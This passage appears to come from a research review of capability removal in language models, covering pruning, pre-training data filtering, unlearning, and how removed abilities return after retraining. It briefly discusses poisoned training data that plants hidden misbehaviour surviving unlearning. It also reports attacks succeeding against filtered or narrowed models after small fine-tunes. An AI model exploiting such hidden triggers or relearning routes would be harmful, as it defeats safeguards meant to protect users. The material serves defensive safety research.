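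It also leaves open whether the simple tasks, like the wooden frame, are needed only temporarily. If the explanation is right, the finished network still computes the simple answers to reach the composite one, so it needs those computations permanently, but it may not need the ability to report the simple answers when asked. An experimenter could test this by training the network further on the composite task alone, then checking whether it still answers the simple ones. Michaud and colleagues trained some networks that way, but they report the effects only on composite tasks.

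### Pruning networks that had learned both tasks

If a model can learn some skills only from broad data, a developer who wants a narrow model may have to train a broad one and then cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two unrelated composite tasks, A and B, each built from its own three simple tasks. They wanted to keep A and remove B.

To remove task B from a network while keeping task A, researchers ablated each neuron, measured how much the loss on A changed, and deleted the neurons that mattered least. Even when they had deleted as many as they could without harming A, a little further training often brought back some of B. Neither task depended on the other, but the two were entangled, and some neurons mattered for simple tasks belonging to both. How entangled they were depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks the same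 procedure removed B permanently.

A penalty called the group lasso separated them. The experimenters trained the network further on task A, while adding to its loss

$$\lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights going into and out of one neuron, along with its bias, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root makes the penalty smaller when weights are concentrated in a few neurons. Weights of 3 and 4 contribute $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ if they are in the same neuron, but $3 + 4 = 7$ if they are in separate neurons. Training therefore drives whole neurons towards zero unless task A needs them.

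After 10,000 steps of this, the network could still perform task A with more neurons pruned than before, and further training could not restore task B at any level of pruning. Task B had become optional in a stronger sense, because its mechanism was gone and A still worked.

A similar experiment on images of handwritten digits suggests that a network can need to be larger to learn a task reliably than to perform it. The task was to classify the even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning a large trained network consistently produced networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons that met this target. Training networks that small from scratch did not consistently meet it, and neither did distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one.

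Michaud and colleagues then took a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and tried to keep only its ability to predict Python code. They deleted neurons and whole channels with low first-order importance scores for Python, then trained the model further on Python documents. For a given final size and amount of data, this worked much better than training a small model from scratch or by distillation.

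Targeted pruning did better than random pruning at first, but further training closed the gap. One model, with half of its neurons and a fifth of its channels removed by targeted pruning, returned to the original loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps. By then, a model with the same number of neurons and channels removed at random had a loss of 1.301.

Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that can be found with the scores. This qualification matters especially for channels, because their scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with the damage from real ablations (both on a logarithmic scale), compared with 0.80 for neurons. The "targeted" choice of channels was therefore close to random.

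The result is also compatible with the seemingly conflicting finding by Kum and colleagues that zeroing half a percent of carefully chosen weights destroys programming in a larger Llama model. Kum and colleagues measured the damage immediately, while Michaud and colleagues measured it after thousands of steps of training on code. A model that depends on particular weights for an ability can still be able to rebuild that ability with other weights through further training. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned models only on Python, so their experiment doesn't show which other capabilities were optional for Python programming.

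### Leaving knowledge out of pre-training

Filtering a language model's training data is the closest thing to the parity experiment at a realistic scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, aiming to keep some of them from ever learning facts relevant to biological weapons. For safety, they tested this with published questions about dual-use biology as a proxy for truly dangerous knowledge.

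Their filter started with a list of technical terms that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. It flagged any training document containing at least two of these terms. The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage on higher-quality text. In a weaker version, a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared nearly half of them, so the filter removed only 4.96% of the documents in that stage. A little of the remaining data was repeated when training the filtered models, which kept the total amount of training equal.

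A model can beat chance on multiple-choice tests of this knowledge without having it. On the standard test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

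The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of physical common sense, everyday situations, text comprehension or general knowledge outside biology, so $T$ is about 1 for these abilities. This result is fairly convincing because the strong filter must have removed a lot of harmless science along with its target. However, the models weren't competitive with the best of their size, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing so much data could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

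The researchers also tested whether the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it, by writing 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asking them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They had learned to read and reason about technical biology without learning these particular facts, much as Merullo and colleagues' edited model could still find answers in a text it was given after losing the ability to recall them.

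To test whether the filtered models could learn the missing knowledge later, O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the kind of biology papers the filter had removed. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times longer than models protected by the best methods applied after training. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the protection from one of those methods but had no effect on the filtered models.

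Three hundred million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' pre-training data, and O'Brien and colleagues say it is a small amount in absolute terms. They expect a shortage of good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since the test questions and accompanying papers cost over $200,000 to prepare. The experiment shows that a model without the knowledge learns it slowly, not that it is unable to learn it.

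### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents also deletes the harmless text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens instead. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and aimed to remove ability in medicine while keeping ability in biology. This is a harder test of keeping a neighbouring ability than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

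A small classifier used the words on both sides of each token to label it as medical or not, because a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. Rathi and Radford then used these labels in two ways. In loss masking, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In removal, a meaningless placeholder replaced each medical token.

One experiment trained models of 521 million parameters after removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens from their training data. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens damaged biology ability less than filtering whole documents. Some of the apparent dependence of biology on medical training data therefore arises because the two subjects share documents, and a finer filter removes that part.

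They express the drop in medical ability as a slowdown, $C / C_0$, where $C$ is the compute used to train the filtered model and $C_0$ is the compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. The model trained with token removal therefore did about as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

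The second figure is probably less exact than it looks. The models in the study span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so a ratio of 7,000 must rely on extending the trend below the smallest ordinary model. Still, the slowdown clearly grew with model size for both kinds of filter, and the largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They often wrote nonsense in answer to health questions, for example that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

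The models trained with token filtering scored slightly lower in biology than the unfiltered model, but not in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Learning medicine may help a model learn biology, or the classifier may have removed some biology by mistake. Such mistakes are likely because the boundary between medicine and biology is blurry. Training a model with an equal number of non-medical biology tokens removed would help distinguish between these explanations.

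Rathi and Radford then trained the filtered models on medical papers until all of them predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on chosen topics, to ordinary models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times. The weak result for document filtering suggests that the model learned a good deal of medicine from the documents left in place.

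### When missing data gets in the way of other lessons

A model may need to know about a subject to learn how to handle it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of the pre-training data of smaller models. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models pre-trained on unfiltered data. Both groups suspected that a model has to learn what harmful behaviour looks like before it can learn to avoid it, which would make understanding toxic text load-bearing during safety training.

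Rathi and Radford looked for the same problem in medicine and didn't find it. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

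Their explanation is that a model can refuse medical questions just by noticing that the words are unfamiliar. This doesn't work for toxic text, which mostly consists of words that also occur in harmless text. A further experiment fits this explanation. A simple classifier reading the filtered models' activations could distinguish medical from non-medical text about as well as with the unfiltered model's, but it struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, which requires having learned medicine.

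O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which a model can show without any special knowledge. The evidence for this is thin because the studies differ in model size, filters and tests.

### Keeping one domain and forgetting the rest

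The filtering experiments remove one subject and keep the others. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make four trained chat models of 1 to 7 billion parameters forget everything except medicine or, in separate runs, everything except mathematics.

The method needs no list of things to forget. The model generates random text of its own, which serves as a sample of whatever it knows. Training then minimises

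$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] + (1 - \lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{keep}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to text $x$, and $D_{\text{keep}}$ is a set of 40,000 medical or mathematical questions with answers. The left-hand term is lowest when the model gives every token the same probability, so it pushes the model towards gibberish. The right-hand term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the domain to keep. In most runs, $\lambda$ was 0.6.

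OLMo-2-7B kept 94% of its average score on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. The table shows what happened to its other abilities, with retention corrected for guessing in the last column.

| Test | Before | After keeping only medicine | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 71.3 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 44.2 | 23.1 | −0.10 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 46.2 | 30.1 | 0.24 |
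| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 59.6 | 35.4 | 0.30 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.3 | 47.9 | 0.45 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.3 | 64.2 | 0.52 |

The model could apparently lose all its ability to solve mathematical word problems and still answer medical questions. School science survived better, probably because it overlaps with medicine. Sasaki and colleagues found that many of the inputs the models still handled normally were about health, care or biology. The comparison lacks a control model fine-tuned on the medical data without any forgetting, which would show how much of the loss came from specialising alone.

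Sasaki and colleagues also tested whether the broad model was necessary. They trained a model with the Llama-3.2-1B design and random starting weights on only the 40,000 medical examples. It never learned to write English, and one of its answers was the word "the" repeated. The version trained on mathematics produced strings such as "2 = 2 = 2" and also scored close to zero. They conclude that a model needs general pre-training before it can develop a working narrow ability.

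Their evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that a model can't learn English from a small set of medical questions. Forty thousand questions and answers probably contain no more than some tens of millions of tokens, whereas a 61-million-parameter model, far smaller than this one, needs about 1.2 billion under Rathi and Radford's training rule. A model trained from scratch on billions of tokens of medical writing would presumably learn English and medicine together, without needing to be taught law or cookery. General language ability is load-bearing for learning medicine, but general knowledge may not be.

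The narrow models refused nearly all harmful requests, including disguised ones, because harmful requests were among the inputs they no longer processed normally. After the models were fine-tuned on only 400 ordinary instructions, about 40% of the attacks succeeded. Sasaki and colleagues infer that the earlier training had suppressed the harmful capabilities without erasing them.

This also weakens the conclusion about mathematics. If the mechanisms for other abilities remained in the network, some of them may still have been helping with medicine, even though the model could no longer use them to answer mathematics questions. The experiment shows that the model can keep its medical ability when it stops solving word problems correctly, but it can't show that this ability would survive deleting every mechanism used to solve them.

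### Derived capabilities

The difference between what a model needs while learning and what it needs while running affects what "unlearning" should mean. Yoon, Jun and No discuss this in their position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), and argue for reserving the term for a strict guarantee. Let $E$ be a precisely specified part of the training data $D$. A procedure exactly unlearns $E$ if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on $D \setminus E$. It approximately unlearns $E$ if the distance between the two distributions, on some stated measure, is at most a tolerance $\tau$.

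The guarantee extends beyond the contents of $E$. Suppose that $E$ helped the model learn a more general skill, which Yoon and colleagues call a derived capability. A model trained without $E$ would lack the skill or have less of it, and the same must be true of any model indistinguishable from that one. So unlearning $E$ properly means losing whatever the model could learn only with $E$, even if the finished model no longer needs $E$.

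The main example is a company that trains its model on worked mathematical solutions generated by a competitor's model, without permission, and later has to make its model unlearn them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores 70 on new mathematics problems and would have scored 55 if trained without the solutions. If the company trains the model to refuse the original questions, the model may seem to have forgotten the solutions. But if it still scores 70 on new problems, it has kept what it gained from them. A score of 40 would also be wrong, because the model would have lost ability it gained from legitimate data.

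Most tests of unlearning would miss this because they check only whether the model stops giving particular answers. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments with poisoned data, which is training text planted to cause a hidden misbehaviour. They count this misbehaviour as a derived capability, and existing unlearning methods often leave it in place. They recommend testing for derived capabilities with new problems and comparing the results with those of a retrained model. Where retraining is too expensive, they suggest using a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the disputed data was added, and stating which one was used.

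One objection is that developers often want to keep these derived abilities. A developer who removes dangerous biology from a model wants to remove the facts but keep any general scientific reasoning they helped to teach. On this view, the retrained model is the wrong target because it is less useful than it needs to be. It may also make up answers where it lacks information, or still give unwanted answers because it learned them from other documents.

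Yoon and colleagues accept most of this. They concede that losing derived capabilities is often uncomfortable, because the data to be forgotten is frequently entangled with performance that people value. They reply that keeping those capabilities is a legitimate goal, but that researchers should call it something else, such as suppression or editing, and judge it by different tests. This seems right, if incomplete. Letting a company keep the benefits would defeat the purpose of a complaint that it had no right to the data, but there is no safety reason to give up a harmless skill because of where it came from.

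How much the two goals conflict depends on $T$. In the parity experiment, the conflict is total, because unlearning the simple tasks in the strict sense would mean losing the composite task too. For the biology facts in *Deep Ignorance*, there is hardly any conflict, because the models trained without them did as well as the others on unrelated tests. Worked solutions that teach a model to reason probably fall in between, but Yoon and colleagues present them as a hypothetical case, without measurements.

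## How retrained models regain lost abilities

A model that has lost a capability can often regain it with much less training than it took to learn. Unlike compensation, this recovery requires further training. It has three possible explanations. The removal may only have suppressed the capability, leaving its mechanism intact but blocking its effect on the output. It may have destroyed part of the mechanism and left traces that make relearning faster. Or it may have destroyed the whole mechanism, so the model has to rebuild the capability, perhaps with other components.

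Several kinds of evidence help to tell these apart, though none is decisive alone.

| Finding | Suppression | Traces | Building anew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that the retraining data doesn't contain come back | Expected | Possible | Not expected |
| Relearning is much faster than in a never-trained baseline | Expected | Expected | Not expected |
| The capability returns without training once the experimenter disables a few components | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |
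| After recovery, ablating the original components removes the capability again | Expected | Likely | Only if it was rebuilt in the same place |

Suppression and traces are the hardest pair to separate, because both predict fast relearning. In practice a removal may also do some of each.

### Measuring savings

Savings are the share of the training that a model is spared because it once had the capability. Let $N_{\text{removed}}$ be the number of examples that the model needs to reach a target score after the removal, and $N_{\text{never}}$ the number that a never-trained baseline needs. Then

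$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{removed}}}{N_{\text{never}}}$$

In an invented example, a team makes a model unlearn Danish, and its score on a translation test falls from 80 to 5. With retraining, the model reaches a score of 70 after 3,000 sentence pairs. A baseline model with the same design and the same training, except for Danish, needs 40,000 pairs to reach that score. Savings are $1 - 3{,}000/40{,}000$, or 0.925, so the unlearned model must have kept much of its Danish.

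A randomly initialised network would be the wrong baseline. It knows no language at all and might need 2 million pairs, which would put the unlearned model's savings at 0.9985. But the never-trained baseline would also have savings of 0.98 ($1 - 40{,}000/2{,}000{,}000$), although it has never seen a word of Danish. It already knows what a sentence is, what the test requires and how related languages work, which makes Danish much easier to learn. Comparison with a random network would count all of that knowledge as memory of Danish.

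The baseline must also really lack the capability. In Rathi and Radford's medical filtering experiments, the model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much retraining as the model treated with RMU, which gives the RMU model savings of 0.92. The model trained on filtered documents had probably picked up some medicine and needed only 1.5 times as much retraining as the RMU model, so using it as the baseline reduces the savings to 0.33.

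Savings also depend on the target score. A damaged model might reach a score of 60 almost immediately and then improve as slowly as the baseline, so the whole learning curve is more informative than a single ratio. Savings can be negative if the removal made the network a worse learner. Savings of zero don't quite prove that nothing survived, since slower learning could cancel out the benefit of any remaining traces.

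The idea that a network keeps traces of what it seems to have forgotten goes back at least to *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987). Hinton and Plaut gave each connection in a small network two weights, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly and soon fades. The network learned a set of associations, then a second set that interfered with the first. When they retrained it on part of the first set, it also improved on the rest of that set.

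Retraining a model on some of the facts it has lost, then testing it on the others, is useful because it needs no baseline. If the facts are arbitrary, so that none can be worked out from another, any fact that returns without appearing in the retraining data must have been in the weights all along. Stone and Jupp later proved that, in simple network models, storing many associations in the same weights necessarily leads to such recovery, and that recovery becomes more likely as the number of weights grows.

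Models can even recover a lost ability by training on something unrelated. Harvey and Stone (1996) showed this in small networks and attributed it to the very large number of directions in which weights can move. In a simplified picture, the weights are at A after the original learning, and damage moves them to B, a distance $r$ away. Learning an unrelated task then moves them towards C, which is also $r$ from A. With very many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so halfway from B to C the weights are only about $r/\sqrt{2}$, or $0.71r$, from A. The old ability can therefore improve for a while and then decline again as the weights approach C.

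### Retraining a model without its core region

Zhang and colleagues, who found the core language region of LLaMA-2, also tested whether a model could recover from losing it. They zeroed the 1% of weights with the highest importance scores in LLaMA-2-7B, then retrained the model on Chinese text from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. In one version, the zeroed weights could change during retraining, and in another, the researchers froze them at zero so that only the other 99% could change. As a control, they removed the 1% of weights with the lowest importance scores, which does almost no damage. The table shows perplexity on Chinese text from another source and on English web text.

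| Chinese training samples | Chinese, weights free | Chinese, weights frozen | English, weights free | English, weights frozen | English, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 254,772,480 | 254,772,480 | 4,244,070 | 4,244,070 | 14.0 |
| 2,000 | 6.05 | 674 | 14.4 | 158,431 | 14.5 |
| 20,000 | 6.56 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 32,506 | 18.7 |
| 50,000 | 6.18 | 9.13 | 31.6 | 12,455 | 29.0 |
| 200,000 | 5.60 | 6.25 | 449 | 5,302 | 488 |

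When the zeroed weights were allowed to change, training on 2,000 samples of Chinese text completely restored the model's Chinese and also restored its English. A model can't learn English from 2,000 samples of Chinese, so its knowledge of English must have survived in the other 99% of the weights, unusable until the zeroed weights were retrained.

With the region's weights frozen, the model needed up to 200,000 samples to recover its Chinese, and it never recovered its English. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the region encodes competence shared by all languages, and that the rest of the network has trouble taking over. They think the model had to relearn basic language rules from Chinese text, so what it learned was biased towards Chinese.

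The frozen result has another possible explanation. The region contains weights that seem to keep the computation stable for the later layers. If a model can't restore those weights, its computation has to be stabilised some other way, and training only on Chinese would favour a way that works only for Chinese. Its English might still be there but in a form that the reorganised network can't use. Retraining the frozen model on a mixture of Chinese and English would help to decide between the two explanations. If English then returned after a few thousand samples, that would suggest the network had kept most of it.

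The quick recovery with free weights fits the fuse explanation better. Two thousand samples are very few for relearning the common rules of 30 languages, but might well be enough to restore a handful of exceptional weights. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the massive activations came back at the same time, though this would be easy to check.

Long training on Chinese also damaged English in the model with free weights, raising its English perplexity from 14.4 to 449. The cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one thing overwrites another, rather than the removal, since the control deteriorated just as much. Forgetting must have affected the frozen model too, so its final English perplexity of 5,302 is only partly an effect of freezing. At 50,000 samples, though, its perplexity was 12,455 while the other two models were near 30, a gap far too large for forgetting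 to explain.

### Where relearned concepts reappear

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, an early study, Lo, Barez and Cohen (2024) looked for where in the network a lost ability returns. They pruned the neurons that responded most to a chosen concept, then retrained the models on named entity recognition, the task of labelling names of people, places and organisations in text. They tracked the concept with a saliency score, which ranks every neuron in the model by how strongly it responds to the concept. A score of 1 means the neuron is among the 100 most responsive. Averaging the scores by layer shows where the concept is concentrated before pruning and after retraining.

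After retraining, the models quickly regained their performance. Advanced concepts moved to earlier layers, and pruned concepts tended to reappear in neurons that already responded to something similar. For example, a neuron that responded to one kind of name could start responding to another kind as well.

The retrained model seems to rebuild the lost concept in a different place, with a head start from related neurons. This head start counts as a trace of the lost concept only if a model that never learned the concept would lack those neurons, so testing for a trace requires such a model as a baseline. Saliency measures only how strongly a neuron responds. Ablating the newly responsive neurons would show whether the recovered performance depends on them.

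More recent evidence suggests that language models can also regain knowledge without moving it to different weights. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) developed an unlearning method based on K-FAC, the approximation to curvature that Merullo and colleagues used to remove memorised text. Further fine-tuning on various datasets weakened the unlearning, but adding the same stored weight change to the fine-tuned model again often suppressed the unwanted outputs. A fixed change to particular weights would be unlikely to work twice if the model had rebuilt the knowledge in different ones. This is compatible with the pruning study, because pruning deletes neurons permanently, while this unlearning method leaves them all in place.

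### Suppression inside the network

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for suppression directly. They unlearned facts about celebrities, such as which country a politician comes from, in Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 models of 3 billion parameters. For a neuron with activation $h$, they estimated its influence on the probability $P$ of the right answer as

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

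A neuron has a positive value if it supports the answer and a negative value if it opposes it. In a made-up example, the neurons carrying a fact contribute 0.6 in total. Unlearning could erase the fact by reducing this to 0.1, or it could produce outputs that look the same by leaving the 0.6 alone and recruiting other neurons that contribute −0.5, which only hides the fact.

The widely used methods that Yang and colleagues examined mostly hid the facts, increasing the opposing influence more than they reduced the supporting influence. Like the first-order importance score, this measure of influence describes only small changes around the current activations, so it can't show what disabling the opposing neurons entirely would do. To prevent hiding, Yang and colleagues added a penalty during unlearning that stops the opposing influence from growing, so that only erasure can lower the probability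 of the answer.

They then retrained the models in two ways and tested them on facts that the retraining hadn't included. Before retraining, accuracy on these facts was 0%. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts, accuracy on the others rose to between 18% and 68% for the six existing methods. After retraining on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it rose to between 14% and 64%. With the new penalty, all four figures were between 5% and 15%.

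The higher figures are good evidence that facts survived unlearning, since one celebrity's nationality can't be worked out from another's. The lower ones are harder to interpret because guessing could produce them. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning once accuracy had dropped to a third, apparently the score for random guessing, so the 0% presumably means that they retested only facts the model then got wrong. A model that guessed again would get about a third of those right without knowing any of them, and most of the figures for the general instructions are no higher than that.

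By the same reasoning, the 5% to 15% scores left by the new method may be too low to indicate real erasure, because a model that had simply lost the facts should score higher by guessing. Many of the percentages are also consistent with test sets of only about 20 questions (68.42% is 13 out of 19), so the smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Recovery from unrelated text

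Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the BLUR benchmark to test how far recovery depends on the subject of the retraining text. They made models unlearn three topics: Harry Potter, hazardous biology and other dangerous science, and a set of famous people. They then fine-tuned the models on one of three kinds of text. Closely related text shared the topic but didn't contain the answers to the test questions. Loosely related text came from a neighbouring subject, such as wizards in general or car brands. The third kind was 20 paragraphs of Lorem ipsum, which is meaningless Latin placeholder text.

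The table shows their results for gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains the model to make chosen text less likely. The score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the new answer.

| Unlearned topic | Before retraining | Closely related text | Loosely related text | Lorem ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
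| Dangerous science | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models recover more when the retraining text is more relevant. They also write that retraining raised the score in every case, but retraining on Lorem ipsum lowered it for famous people under all three unlearning methods they tested. Small rises are weak evidence of recovery because the score counts ordinary words such as "the" and "was" along with the forgotten facts, so a model that writes more normally again will score higher even if it has recalled none of those facts.

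Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute the role of relevance. They point out that the three kinds of text differed in length, so the models received different amounts of training. When they gave every model the same number of training steps and recorded its best score during retraining, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. Scores rose and fell, and some peaked partway through, as the simplified geometry would predict.

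The researchers' own explanation is shared syntax, meaning that the retraining text has the same sentence patterns as the forgotten text. They tested this on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They took a Llama-2-7B model that had learned the whole set and made it unlearn ten of the authors. The test questions gave an author's date and place of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set had other questions about the same ten authors, and the other had name questions about different authors.

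To measure similarity of form, they counted the fewest single-character changes $d$ that turn one text into the other, and divided by the length of the longer text:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one insertion, so their similarity is $1 - 1/4$, or 0.75. The name questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

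In one experiment, a model underwent 50 steps of gradient ascent to unlearn the names of ten authors. Retraining it on other facts about those authors brought back none of the names, even though the retraining data contained them. Retraining on the names of different authors brought the original ten names back within a small number of steps. This is one of the most convincing results on recovery because the data that worked never mentioned the ten authors. The model can't have learned from that data that an author is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so the name must have survived in the weights.

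Yoon, Hong and colleagues explain this by separating each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and a keyword (the name). During unlearning, the loss on the template rose faster than the loss on the name. The method had mostly taught the model to avoid a familiar way of answering, so retraining it to answer that way about other authors was enough to undo the unlearning. When the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, the two losses rose about equally, and after 50 steps of unlearning no amount of the same retraining brought the names back. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

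The case for shared syntax is weaker in the BLUR results. Lorem ipsum scores 0.18 for similarity to the Harry Potter questions, and text about Harry Potter scores 0.19. Any two pieces of text share some letters, so these scores are probably close to the lowest possible, and they can't explain much. TOFU is also unusually repetitive. Shared syntax clearly matters when the forgotten material follows a template, but it is unknown whether it matters as much for broad capabilities such as programming.

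### Faster relearning at an equal score

Models with the same current score can relearn at different speeds. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) fine-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to write film reviews in a positive tone, trained the tone back out, and then repeated the original training. They compared only models whose scores had returned to about the same level before the last round. The longer a model's first round of training had been, the faster it changed in the last round. The same happened with negative reviews and with safety training.

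One explanation is that a model's overall tendency can return to its old level while the way the model expresses it stays changed. Suppose a model's next word is positive half the time. At first, "superb" and "charming" are equally likely when the word is positive, and the training reviews always use "superb". In the simplest version of the theory, the training data's pull on the positive tendency equals the probability of "superb" among the positive words, which is 0.5. If earlier training has raised that probability to 0.9, the pull is 0.9, even though the next word is still positive only half the time. An opposing force in the theory also grows, but by less.

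This is evidence that a model can keep traces of earlier training without keeping a hidden mechanism behind a block. Huang and colleagues say their experiments are consistent with the theory but don't directly measure the forces in it, which are too large to compute for a language model. Tone is also more a tendency than a capability. All of the models could write a positive review from the start, so the experiments show savings in relearning a tendency, which may differ from savings in relearning a lost ability.

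### Training a new network on the old one's outputs

If an unlearned model still contains the mechanism for a capability, copying only its behaviour into a new network should leave the mechanism behind. Lee and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the study in which a small model regained its ability in Korean. They trained the 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the baseline on only the English.

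Lee and colleagues trained two networks, the bilingual model and one that started from random weights, to imitate the baseline's predictions on both English and Korean text. Both ended up with nearly the same outputs as the baseline, so no test of their answers could have told them apart. The researchers then trained all three on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the network that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the baseline. The same happened when the capabilities to forget were multiplication and division.

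The result shows that behaviour alone can't establish that a model has lost an ability. The bilingual model behaved like one that had never seen Korean, yet it had kept much of what it needed to use the language. Its high savings in retraining rule out relearning from scratch, but they don't show whether the ability had been suppressed or survived only as traces.

In practice, a developer who wants to remove a capability has no baseline model to imitate that was trained without it. Lee and colleagues therefore applied an ordinary unlearning method to the bilingual model and trained a new network, the student, to imitate the unlearned model. The training text still included Korean, but the student could only copy the unlearned model's useless predictions for it. Students trained this way resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as well as the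 baseline.

A student model can lose an unwanted ability only as thoroughly as the model it copies did. On the arithmetic task, the unlearning method RMU cut accuracy to 6.8% on multiplication and division, the unwanted skills, and to 62% on addition and subtraction. MaxEnt, which trains the model to be maximally uncertain on the unwanted questions, cut accuracy to 1.3% and 80%, respectively. Students of the RMU model relearned multiplication and division faster than the other students did, but more slowly than the RMU model itself.

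The main drawback is cost, because training a student from random weights takes about as much computation as training a new model. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. If $\alpha$ is 0, the student is the unlearned model itself, and if both are 1, it is a random network. More damage made the student more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took more compute. This trade-off was roughly linear for Korean, while for arithmetic the damage made a meaningful difference only when $\alpha$ was about 0.55 or higher.

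At the strongest settings, the students were as resistant as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computation. That figure counts only training steps, not the computation needed to run the unlearned model and produce the outputs the students copied. The method may save more on labelling, because filtering requires somebody to classify all of the training data, while this method needed labels for only 0.01% of it.

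The method's results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. Lee and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and tested the model on published questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The method slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers suspect the students were trained too little, since they saw only 0.015% as much text as the original pre-training used. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the method's clear successes are still confined to very small models.

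### Does a quick return mean that nothing was removed?

A higher score after retraining doesn't always mean that a capability came back, so a quick rise in the score doesn't by itself show that the capability was never removed. The retraining may have taught the model the format of the test, or a model that was avoiding the right answers may have gone back to guessing. The evidence is much better when the test covers material that the retraining left out, as with the English of LLaMA-2 and the names of the fictitious authors.

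Saying that a capability returns "quickly" also requires a comparison. Two thousand samples are few next to pre-training, but any competent model can learn some things from that many. Few studies of recovery include a baseline model that was never trained on the capability, mostly because pre-training a second model is expensive. Without that baseline, a fast return could mean only that the capability is easy to learn for a model with the right general knowledge. The same caveat applies to most of the gains after layer removal.

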